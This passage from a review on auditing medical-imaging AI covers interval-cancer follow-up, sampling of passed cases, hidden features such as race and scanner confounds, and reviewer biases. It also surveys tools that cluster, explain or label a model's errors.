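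For some diseases, reviewers must wait years to identify false negatives. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, enrolled more than 105,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had already found a false-positive rate of 1.5% with or without AI. The main result was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) could not publish that rate, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, until more than three years after enrolment ended. An auditor would still have to check each mammogram, because some of these cancers may not have been visible at screening.

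Without that wait, an audit would leave out most of the worst misses. Of the 26 Norwegian cancers with the lowest AI score, 23 were interval cancers, so a researcher who collected only cancers found at screening would have had three to review. Leaving out interval cancers can also make progress look better than it is. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), a newer version of a mammography system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers.

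The remedy is to check a random sample of the cases the model passes. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends this for systems that report normal films without a radiologist, because hospitals can no longer audit discrepancies between the system and a radiologist. In a national sample of US hospitals, only 58.1% monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026).

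A small random sample may contain few misses or none, so random checks are better for putting an upper limit on the miss rate than for finding errors to review. A hospital can find more misses by sampling heavily from cases scored just below the threshold, as long as it also samples the lowest scores, where the model's most confident misses would be. To estimate the overall miss rate, it then has to weight each case by one divided by its chance of selection.

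Reviewers who look at the same image again cannot find disease that it does not show, and doctors cannot ethically biopsy every patient who seems healthy. Matching discharged patients with a cancer registry avoids both problems and also identifies those later diagnosed at another hospital. NICE lists England's national registry as a possible source of data on DERM.

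## Why an auditor may not recognise a pattern in front of them

An auditor can have plenty of errors from one failure mode and still not recognise it. They may be unable to see the feature that the errors share, or may see it and not consider it important. A ready explanation, such as "that was a subtle one", can end the search early, and mixing errors from several failure modes can make each mode harder to recognise. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as re-reading mammograms or deciding whether to trust a model. None of the experiments below involved auditing a model's errors, so they show how an audit could go wrong but not how often it does.

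### Features that people cannot see

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays (AUC 0.91 to 0.99), chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81). The chest X-ray networks did well even on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from medical images.

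The researchers could not find out what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. One ninth of an X-ray was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole film. The networks still predicted race well when a filter left only the finest detail and the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray.

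Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, gave the same task to three radiologists, each with over ten years of experience in chest imaging. The radiologists judged sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than guessing on race. On the same X-rays, a simple classifier that used the internal features of an existing chest X-ray model identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. The radiologists had no training for the task, so people might still be able to learn it, but an auditor would have had no training either.

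Later research has found that models recognise race partly from the way hospitals take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes view position, meaning whether the beam passes through the chest from the front or the back, as a major contributor. It also cites evidence that a count of the grey levels in an X-ray, without any of the anatomy, is enough to predict race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* attributes race prediction from heart ultrasound videos to known confounders, and those predictions transferred poorly between hospitals. These explanations are incomplete. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could still recognise race when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, although view position can vary even on a single machine.

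A model that can detect race may not use it to diagnose disease. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) recovered race from the internal features of six image models with an average AUC of 0.83. When they removed the part of those features that a linear formula could link to race, the AUC for detecting chest abnormalities fell by only 0.0015. Removing heart failure in the same way lowered it by 0.018, although heart failure was harder to recover than race. A more flexible network could still recover race after the removal, with an AUC of 0.91, so the models may use race in ways that this method cannot detect.

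Performance nevertheless differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069 in AUC. The researchers link this difference to how common each abnormality is in each group. An auditor who had only the films could hardly have noticed the gap. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend that datasets include self-reported race where possible, and that developers check performance by race, sex and age.

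A developer can sometimes weaken an invisible signal without knowing what it is. Sutariya and Petersen cropped chest X-rays to the area around the lungs before training a disease model. On films from another hospital, the AUC for recovering race from the model fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis barely changed (0.742 to 0.738). On films from the training hospital, cropping made no real difference to either AUC.

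### Scanners and hospital routines

Details of a patient's care can leave traces in an image too. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays. From the X-ray alone, the models could predict which type of scanner was used (AUC 1.00), whether the order was marked as a priority (0.79) and whether there was a fracture (0.78). Hospital details alone, such as the scanner and the department, predicted fractures better (0.89).

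To find out whether the fracture model relied on such details, they compared its scores on 207 fracture films with its scores on about as many films without a fracture, chosen in four ways. If both groups come from similar patients, scanners and departments, those details no longer help the model, and it has to recognise the fracture itself.

| How the comparison films were chosen | AUC for fracture |
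|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital details | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance. Matching may have made the comparison films harder, for example by selecting older patients with worn joints, but a model that could detect fractures should still have scored higher.

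A radiologist reviewing this model's errors would probably have learned little from looking at the bones. The missed fractures would tend to be in patients whose details were unusual for a fracture, such as a younger patient on a scanner that the hospital rarely uses for injuries, and the fractures themselves might have nothing in common. This is an inference from the matching experiment, but it is another reason to keep such details in each case's file.

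Models do not always rely on such details. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a detector built by Gale and colleagues, who belong to the Adelaide group behind the hip audit. The detector's AUC was 0.99 with or without matching, though fewer details were available to match on. The first model was trained on only 572 fracture films, which may be why it learned so little about fractures.

### Failures in the frequency content of images

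Hospitals at least record which scanner they used. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, looked for failures linked to a property that nobody records. A Fourier transform breaks an image into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry edges, fine texture and noise. For each film, the researchers averaged the strength of the waves at each frequency:

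P(r) = average of |F(u, v)| over all points (u, v) at distance r from the centre

Here F is the Fourier transform of the film and r is the frequency. The result is one curve per film. They then grouped films with similarly shaped curves, using this distance between films i and j:

d(i, j) = 1 − correlation(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)

Correlation doesn't depend on the overall height or scale of a curve, so two films with the same balance of coarse and fine detail count as close even if one has a stronger signal throughout.

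The researchers trained a separate network on 39,000 Stanford chest X-rays for each of three findings: atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), consolidation and fluid around the lung. They tested each network on 1,698 to 2,978 X-rays from four collections. The AUC varied more between the frequency groups than between random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of positive cases, sometimes nearly twice as much.

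That comparison pooled the four collections, so the frequency groups may partly reflect which hospital the films came from, and the networks could do worse at some hospitals for unrelated reasons. A second analysis avoided this problem by treating each unfamiliar collection separately. Films with unusual curves often had a much lower AUC than the rest, but in a Spanish collection their AUC was higher for two of the three findings. An unusual curve is therefore weak evidence that the model fails on such films, but it is a reason to check how the model does on them.

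Halimi and colleagues report that visible and demographic differences do not readily explain the gaps. A radiologist can see heavy blur or noise on a film, but probably not a slight change in the shape of its frequency curve.

### Visible features that nobody suspects

An auditor can also overlook a plainly visible feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can find a shortcut with the help of software that explains a model's predictions. They built the shortcuts themselves so that they would know the right answer in advance. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding a pair of vertical stripes or blurring the background.

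They then checked that each model really relied on the mark:

score = P(model picks the marked class after the mark is added, given that it picked another class before)

A model counted as defective if it had a score above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every mark and every class.

In the main experiment, 200 people judged models that identify dog breeds. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on a shortcut and told the other group nothing. Participants saw either the model's predictions alone or the predictions with one of three explanations:

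- **Heat map.** A method called SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that most affect the prediction.
- **Concept scores.** A method called TCAV measures how strongly a named concept, such as floppy ears, affects a class.
- **Influential examples.** The software shows the training images that most affected the prediction.

Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

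| | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Defective model, not warned | Defective model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who were not warned did not reject the defective model, whichever explanation they saw. Among people who were warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected it. The warning did not help people who saw only predictions, and they rated the defective model above the sound one.

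Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are ineffective when the user doesn't know the shortcut. Even without a warning, though, people who saw heat maps or concept scores gave the defective model a median rating one point lower than the sound one, so they seem to have noticed something. But a middling rating of 3 would not keep a defective model out of use.

Concept scores can confirm a suspicion about a hospital tag but can't raise one, because somebody has to name a concept before the software can score it. When the researchers scored only ordinary concepts, such as the bones a radiologist checks to judge a child's age, they could not statistically distinguish a defective model from a sound one.

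Heat maps can also mislead. The researchers compared them with an ideal map that highlighted only the shortcut, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. For defective hand X-ray models tested on films with the tag, four heat-map methods scored 0.65 to 0.81. When the shortcut was a blurred background, they scored only 0.13 to 0.21. Maps for sound models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal map for a defective model, so an auditor could easily conclude that the sound models relied on the tag.

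These results only partly carry over to error audits. The participants judged a whole model rather than reading through its mistakes. The study describes them by their experience with machine learning, which about a quarter lacked, and reports no clinicians among them. A radiologist would know at once that a hospital tag has nothing to do with a child's bone age, but radiologists also see tags all day and have learned to ignore them.

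Experts searching for one thing can miss something much larger, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. Drew, Võ and Wolfe demonstrated this in 2013 by inserting a picture of a gorilla into a lung CT scan. Of 24 radiologists searching the scan for nodules, 20 did not report it. In the same way, an auditor studying the bone in a missed fracture could overlook a marker in the corner of the film.

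Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations do contain evidence of the shortcut, but often in a form that people cannot perceive. They replaced the human judge with a classifier trained to tell explanations of defective models from those of sound ones. On simple drawn shapes with a small square as the shortcut, it judged new models with 80% accuracy from heat maps and 89% from influential examples, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on images without the square. But it had learned from 70 defective models with that same shortcut, and an auditor facing an unknown shortcut has no such examples.

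### Explanations that end the search too early

An auditor can easily explain almost any miss by saying the case was subtle. That is often true, but the auditor judges the case already knowing that the model got it wrong, and knowing the outcome can change how a case looks (hindsight bias).

The best measurements come from breast screening. When a woman develops an interval cancer, reviewers may re-examine her last screening mammogram to decide whether the original readers missed something. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* uses a middle category, "minimal signs", for cancers that are visible in retrospect but too subtle to count as missed. Reviewers draw the line between "minimal signs" and missed cancers differently depending on what they know.

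In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six radiologists re-read the mammograms of 231 interval cancers. They classed 20% to 23% of the cancers as missed when the review was blind and the films were mixed with others, and 34% to 36% when the review was informed. Some of that difference may reflect real information, because a later mammogram can show a reviewer where to look.

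*Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) summarises a study that removed this advantage by not showing readers the later films. When 59 interval cancers were mixed with 416 other screening films, readers classed 12% to 15% of the cancers as missed. When they reviewed the interval cancers alone, they classed 25% to 27% as missed. The only new information they had about each film was that a cancer had followed it.

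Even mixing in normal films may not fully blind a reviewer. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, disguised 21 old films as current ones and slipped them into radiologists' daily work, never more than one at a time. The radiologists classed three of the cancers as missed. In an earlier review, readers who saw the interval cancers mixed with normal films, but knew they were taking part in a special review, had classed six as missed. A difference of three films is weak evidence, but it is in the same direction as in the larger studies.

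An error auditor usually knows even more than these informed readers, including the right answer and that the model got it wrong. This could distort the audit in two opposite ways. A nodule looks more obvious to someone who knows where it is, so the auditor may class an ordinary miss as a surprising one. But the auditor may also reason that the nodule must have been hard to see because the model missed it. The mammogram studies measured something close to the first effect but did not test the second, which is the one that would end an audit early.

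The invented figures below show how knowing which nodules a model missed could affect an auditor's judgement. Two auditors look at 40 nodules that the model missed and 40 that it found, and mark which ones are subtle. Only the first auditor knows which nodules the model missed.

| | Marked subtle among 40 missed | Marked subtle among 40 found |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor who knows the outcome | 26 (65%) | 10 (25%) |
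| Auditor who does not | 20 (50%) | 16 (40%) |

The first auditor would conclude that the model fails on subtle nodules and stop there. The second would have good reason to keep looking, because their marks leave most of the misses unexplained.

Expectation can also lead a reviewer to find something that isn't there. McCann reports that readers at one screening unit, when shown only interval cancers, picked the wrong area or the wrong breast almost as often as the right one. Two of the three readers in the mixed review also chose wrongly nearly as often as correctly, so knowing that a cancer had followed was not the only cause. The later diagnosis exposed those mistakes, but an auditor who blames a miss on a dark film or a tilted pelvis has no later diagnosis to check that explanation against.

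Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an idea one already holds, could add to the problem. An auditor who suspects a tilted pelvis after a few films may start counting slight tilts they would not have noticed before. The mammogram studies did not measure this effect.

Screening researchers limit the effect of hindsight by doing a blind reading first. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists re-read 110 screening examinations that had looked normal at the time, in women who later turned out to have cancer. All five saw nothing suspicious in 53 of them, and the team classed those as true negatives without further review. They discussed the other 57 while looking at the later images. An auditor can describe a model's errors in the same order, as in blind adjudication. *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast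 cancers* recommends using both blind and informed review because reviewers learn from the informed stage.

### Several causes in one pile

Even an unbiased auditor can fail to recognise a pattern because of the mix of cases. In an invented example, a model has missed 12 collapsed lungs for four different reasons, with three misses for each. The auditor also has 100 collapsed lungs that the model found.

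| Feature | Among 12 missed | Among 100 found |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor wires across the chest | 7 (58%) | 58 (58%) |
| Patient lying down | 3 (25%) | 5 (5%) |
| Very dark film | 3 (25%) | 5 (5%) |
| Air hidden behind the collarbone | 3 (25%) | 5 (5%) |
| Skin fold over the lung | 3 (25%) | 5 (5%) |

An auditor who reads only the misses will notice the wires, which are unrelated to the errors. Each real cause appears on only three films, so it looks like a coincidence, even though it is five times as common among the misses as among the cases the model found.

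A cause is especially hard to spot if its feature is common anyway. Suppose that one cause produces a share s of the errors, and that its feature also appears by chance in a share b of the other errors. The auditor then sees the feature in this share of the whole pile:

s + (1 − s) × b

Suppose one cause produces 20% of the errors, and the films it affects all share a feature. If that feature appears in only 5% of the other errors, it will appear in 24% of all errors. An auditor reviewing 30 errors would see it in about seven, where chance alone would give one or two. If the feature appears in 50% of the other errors, it will appear in 60% of all errors, or 18 in 30 instead of 15. Hardly anyone would notice three extra films, even though the cause is just as important in both cases.

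The opposite problem is a single cause that looks different every time. Take a model that flags any abnormality on a chest X-ray, and suppose that the auditor describes four of its misses like this:

| Film | The auditor's description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Thin rim of air at the very top of the left lung |
| 2 | Broken rib on the far right |
| 3 | Air under the diaphragm, near the bottom of the film |
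| 4 | Lump in the soft tissue by the armpit |

These are four different conditions in four parts of the body, and an auditor who sorts errors by diagnosis would put each in its own category. But all four abnormalities lie near the edge of the film, and in this invented case the software trims the edges before passing the image to the model. The auditor could find the cause by recording the position of each abnormality as well as the diagnosis. Opening the trimmed image that the model received would be quicker, because none of the four abnormalities is on it.

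## Tools that sort or explain errors for the auditor

Sorting errors by diagnosis can split up errors that have the same cause. Software can take over part of the auditor's work by grouping errors in other ways, showing what would change the model's answer, or describing possible patterns in words.

| Tool | What it does for the auditor | What it leaves to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering on internal features | Groups similar cases and picks out groups with many errors | Seeing what a group has in common, and testing it |
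| Slice discovery that weighs errors | Does the same with more attention to errors, and sometimes suggests a name | Checking the name, and finding similar cases that the model got right |
| Counterfactual images | Shows which changes to an image alter the model's answer | Naming the changes, judging whether they are medically relevant, and measuring how many errors they cause |
| Failure reports from users | Supplies a first description of each error, and sometimes the errors themselves | Verifying the errors, grouping the reports and testing the patterns |
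| Language models | Writes candidate patterns, or sorts errors into categories | Judging whether a pattern makes sense, and confirming it on fresh cases |

### Clustering on a model's internal features

An image-recognition network turns each image into a long list of numbers, called a feature vector, and calculates its answer from that list. The network treats images with similar vectors as similar, so a program can use the vectors to group images before anyone has labelled what they show. One simple method, k-means, starts with k points, assigns each image to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its images, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

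Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means to look for weak subclasses:

1. Take all the test films with one label, such as pneumothorax, including those the model got right, and extract their feature vectors from just before the network's final output.
2. Run k-means four times, with k set to 2, 3, 4 and 5.
3. In each run, consider only clusters of more than 100 films, and pick the two whose error rates differ most.
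4. Of the resulting pairs, keep the one whose centres are farthest apart.

The auditor then compares the high-error cluster with the low-error one. The researchers tried this on the CXR14 chest X-rays from the chest-drain audit and on MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal".

| Films | Feature | High-error cluster | Low-error cluster | All films with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
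| Chest, pneumothorax | Chest drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Limb, abnormal | Metal hardware | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Limb, abnormal | Degenerative joint disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

An auditor who looked at 20 chest films from each cluster would see a drain on about three films in one set and 17 in the other, a difference that would be hard to overlook. But the researchers already knew about the drains, and they did not test whether someone unaware of the problem would identify the difference between the clusters.

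On the limb films, the two clusters were nearly alike, even though the model's AUC was 0.98 on films with metal hardware and only 0.76 on films with degenerative joint disease. This is probably because a network's features mostly represent the information it uses. A network that relies on drains must represent them, but one that has learned little about worn joints need not separate them from other films. The training labels also made degenerative disease hard to learn, since only about 60% of the films with it were labeled "abnormal".

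### Clustering that takes errors into account

K-means forms clusters before the errors are considered, so a cluster may contain a weak subclass along with many unrelated cases. Slice discovery methods such as Domino and PlaneSpot use the model's output when forming clusters.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, took the features from a separate model trained on images paired with text. Domino fits a statistical model in which each case belongs to one of several clusters. The strength of a case's claim to cluster j is

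P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

Here z is the case's feature vector, y is the reference label and ŷ is the model's prediction. The user sets γ, which controls how much errors affect the clustering. When γ is zero, Domino clusters cases by appearance alone.

Suppose the film of a missed pneumothorax looks twice as typical of cluster A as of cluster B, and the clusters are the same size. Every case has the same label, so the label makes no difference. The model misses 40% of the cases in A and 60% of those in B. With γ = 1, the film belongs in A, because 2 × 0.4 is more than 1 × 0.6. With γ = 10, it belongs in B, because 0.6¹⁰ is about 29 times as large as 2 × 0.4¹⁰. A high γ produces clusters full of errors, but risks grouping films that have little else in common.

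Domino can also propose a name for a cluster. It averages the cluster's features, subtracts the average for the whole class, and picks the phrase closest to the result from a long list. In tests on everyday photographs, the top phrase was the correct name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases.

PlaneSpot comes from Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. It uses the audited model's own features but first compresses them into a two-dimensional map. Each case then has three numbers: its two map coordinates and the model's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a weight. PlaneSpot clusters the cases on these three numbers and ranks each cluster by

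error rate × number of errors

If each cluster's score is its error rate times its number of errors, a cluster with 60 errors in 200 cases scores 0.3 × 60 = 18, and one with nine errors in ten cases scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The cluster with more errors ranks first here, which suits a developer with limited time, but an auditor looking for rare, dangerous failures should read further down the list.

Both methods miss many weak spots. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test problems from photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings, each with a known weak group, and Domino identified the group in 36% of them. Plumb and colleagues planted weak spots by mislabelling some of the training images. On simple drawn shapes, PlaneSpot found 88% of the planted weak spots and Domino 64%. On real photographs, they found only 48% and 38%, even though the researchers had relaxed the standard for a match.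 Both methods did worse when a model had several weak spots, partly because they merged them into one cluster, and both were less likely to find the rarer ones. Auditors face the same two difficulties, and these are where they most need help.

In the Domino experiments, features from an outside model generally worked better than the audited model's own, but the advantage was much smaller when the weakness came from a shortcut. This fits the k-means results, where the model's own features revealed the drains but not the worn joints. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect should probably try both sets of features.

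In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ran a simplified version of Domino on medical images. Their model for detecting enlarged hearts was about 90% accurate in most of the groups this method found, but below 60% in some. Splitting the patients by recorded details such as age and sex revealed no group that weak. In a test on skin lesions, accuracy was only 5% in one group.

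The skin result is less striking than it sounds. The group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so an accuracy of 5% means that at least about 680 were false positives. Domino clusters partly on the model's prediction, and malignant lesions are rare in this dataset, so a cluster of mostly flagged lesions would inevitably have very low accuracy. The software may have done little more than collect the false positives, which an auditor does at the start. It would be more useful to know what those lesions have in common, but the researchers do not report asking a dermatologist.

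### Whether people name the right pattern

A cluster is useful to an auditor only if it leads to a correct description of where the model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether clusters do this. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs, then ran Domino and PlaneSpot on its results for aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, they also made groups by picking misclassified photographs at random. Each of the three methods produced 20 groups, for a total of 60.

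Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups without knowing how the researchers had made them. For each group, a student saw up to 20 photographs with the errors outlined in red, wrote a hypothesis about where the model does badly, and marked the photographs that fitted it. This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

To test a hypothesis, the researchers searched for other photographs of the same object that matched the description, and checked the matches by eye. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the object. They found enough photographs (at least 15) for 136 of the 180 hypotheses, so the results leave out descriptions of the rarest cases.

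| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Average number of photographs fitting the description |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. This difference is large and is good evidence that sorting errors can help people find real patterns. But about a quarter of the testable hypotheses from Domino's groups were wrong, as were half of those from PlaneSpot's.

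Hypotheses that fitted the photographs well were also no more likely to be correct. Those whose descriptions matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the testable hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot. Plumb and colleagues explain how this can happen. If a model recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people, a program that searches for errors may return only the 10% it missed. "Zebras with people" then describes the group perfectly, and the user wrongly concludes that the model always fails on such photographs. Targeted relabelling would expose the mistake.

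The three students often described the same group differently. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. An audit team could therefore have several people describe each group separately and test every description.

The exact percentages depend on how the researchers searched for matching photographs. Their search software favours typical views, and the model recognised 88% of the broccoli in photographs the software picked, compared with 58% of all the broccoli, so they compared each set of matches with another sample found in the same way. In a small trial with five descriptions, a different search method lowered the model's average accuracy on the matching photographs from 47% to 30%. The three sources ranked in the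 same order under every method they tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the figures of 35%, 49% and 73%.

The experiment also had no group that guessed without seeing any errors. Some of the 35% may come from common sense about which photographs are difficult, so the figure does not measure how much people learned by reading the random errors.

The participants were students looking at familiar objects, so it is hard to say how experts would do with cases from their own field. A radiologist might recognise a meaningful feature that a student would miss, but X-rays also differ from each other more subtly than photographs of giraffes do. Johnson and colleagues expect that clinicians might interpret the groups differently, which is a reason to repeat the experiment with them.

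### Images altered until the answer changes

A counterfactual image is an image altered until the model gives a different answer. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, contrasts it with a heat map, which can highlight a mole but can't show whether its colour, texture or shape mattered. Heat maps are also poorly suited to changes that cover the whole image, and they did badly at revealing a blurred background in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues.

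DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it:

- **DeepDerm** is a reproduction of a well-known academic model, trained on the original data.
- **ModelDerm 2018** is an academic model, a later version of which has approval for use in Europe.
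- **Scanoma** and **Smart Skin Cancer Detection** are smartphone apps for the public.
- **SIIM-ISIC** is a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 melanoma competition.

For each classifier, the researchers trained one image generator on close-ups taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for examining skin) and another on ordinary clinical photographs. They penalised a generator for producing an unrealistic image, missing the intended classifier score, or changing the image so much that the generator could not restore the original. They lowered the last penalty until the changes were large enough for people to see.

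The generator then made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists rejected images with visible defects, which left 192 photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. They compared the versions independently, without knowing which classifier was involved or which version it had called malignant.

For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in their own words. The team grouped these descriptions into a standard list, much as an auditor builds an error taxonomy. The dermatologists used the list for the remaining pairs but could still add anything new. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so reading all 960 would take one person about 24 hours.

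The most common difference, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs, was how dark the lesion was. The classifiers usually rated darker lesions as more malignant, as dermatologists do. ModelDerm instead rated darker lesions as less malignant on dermatoscope images, a type of image it had never been trained on. Several classifiers also responded to recognised signs of melanoma, such as multiple colours and an irregular network of pigment.

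Other influences on the predictions had little to do with the lesion. Hair on the surrounding skin usually shifted predictions for dermatoscope images towards benign. Nearby brown spots made some classifiers more likely to predict malignancy and others less likely. On clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin consistently shifted predictions towards malignant, most noticeably for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on light skin. The generator may change skin tone and lighting together, so the images could not be used to tell which caused the shift, but either would be a concern for patients with dark skin.

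The classifiers also responded to how pink an image was. The researchers tested this separately by using software to shift the colour of 20,260 dermatoscope images without changing anything else. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The evidence for most of the other features is weaker because there was no reliable way to change one without changing the rest.

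Counterfactual images provide evidence that a set of errors cannot. If many of Scanoma's false alarms were moles on smooth skin, those moles might also be darker than average or belong to younger patients, and the auditor would have to separate these factors statistically. The two versions of a counterfactual image show the same lesion on the same patient, so most of these differences disappear. The method also works on cases the model gets right, so it could reveal a shortcut that causes no errors in the test set.

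Counterfactual images cannot show how often a feature leads to a wrong answer. The dermatologists' counts measure how often they saw a change, which depends partly on what the generator tends to alter and what the human eye notices. A subtle change with a large effect might appear in few of their notes. Auditors also learn little from this method about features that are rare in the photographs. After such an audit, somebody still has to compare the model's error rates on, say, smooth and textured skin.

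### Failure reports from users

Users can describe the errors they experience. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) showed paid online workers photographs on which an eyeglass detector had failed and asked them why they thought it had failed. They collected 163 short reports. Software extracted the key phrases and arranged them on a map with similar phrases close together. Ten AI practitioners then used the map to form hypotheses about the failures. Seven suspected glasses with thin, clear or no rims, and five suspected dark lenses.

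The reports are only leads, because they leave out the cases the model got right and the reasons they give for the errors are guesses. Even so, adding 673 images of the kinds the model was suspected of getting wrong to the training data generally improved it more than adding 644 ordinary images of people with and without glasses, although the benefit shrank as the original training set grew.

The approach suits tasks where the user can see both the input and the mistake, which rules out most missed diagnoses.

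### Patterns proposed by language models

Recent tools use a language model to suggest patterns, sometimes together with a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text. *LADDER* (2024) prompts a language model to suggest what the misclassified images of a class might lack, then tests each suggestion. It defines a weak group as a set of cases without some attribute, such as pneumothorax patients without chest tubes. This could help auditors notice missing features, which are easy to overlook. LADDER outperformed earlier methods at finding known weak groups, especially in medical images.

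Later systems do more of the checking themselves, though *VISLIX* (2025) keeps a person involved throughout. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lists possible biases in an image classifier, runs experiments, and revises the list until several experiments support a conclusion. *GH-ESD* (2025) generates hypotheses about where a model fails to locate or outline objects, and verifies them statistically. It includes a benchmark of weak groups defined by experts, so researchers can check whether such tools find those groups.

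For written output, *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) has a language model work through errors and create a new category when no existing one fits. The model is told to make the label specific but leave out names, dates and other details of the single example. An auditor needs the same balance so that each category explains its errors but still covers more than one case.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could save an auditor a lot of marking. A program selects a few errors, typically those with the least certain classification, and a person marks whether they belong to the same pattern. On several groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, the program sorted the rest with competitive accuracy using only 2% to 10% of the available labels.

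A program that suggests hundreds of patterns will also suggest many that arise by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, 2026) presents a check for this called JANUS. For each property, such as "the answer is near the end of the document", JANUS compares the error rates of examples with and without it. It then shuffles the property's yes/no labels among the examples and repeats the calculation to estimate how large a difference chance can produce. In an experiment where a language model had to look up codes in tables, JANUS confirmed that errors were more common when the task needed more lookups. On samples from two public benchmarks, it confirmed none of the properties tested, while another program, SliceLine, reported groups with high error rates.

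In simulations with no real patterns, JANUS could report more false patterns than a standard correction for multiple tests, depending on its settings. But software has an advantage over a radiologist because it can record every pattern it considered, so a statistician can correct for the number. If the language model read the errors before making its suggestions, the team still needs fresh cases, for the same reason that a human auditor does.

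*AlphaDiana* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol with two human reviewers. All three separately labelled errors in records of AI agents at work, using the same 17 categories.

| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 86.8% | 0.47 (0.39 to 0.55) |
| Language model with each person, averaged | 88.0% | 0.54 (0.47 to 0.60) |

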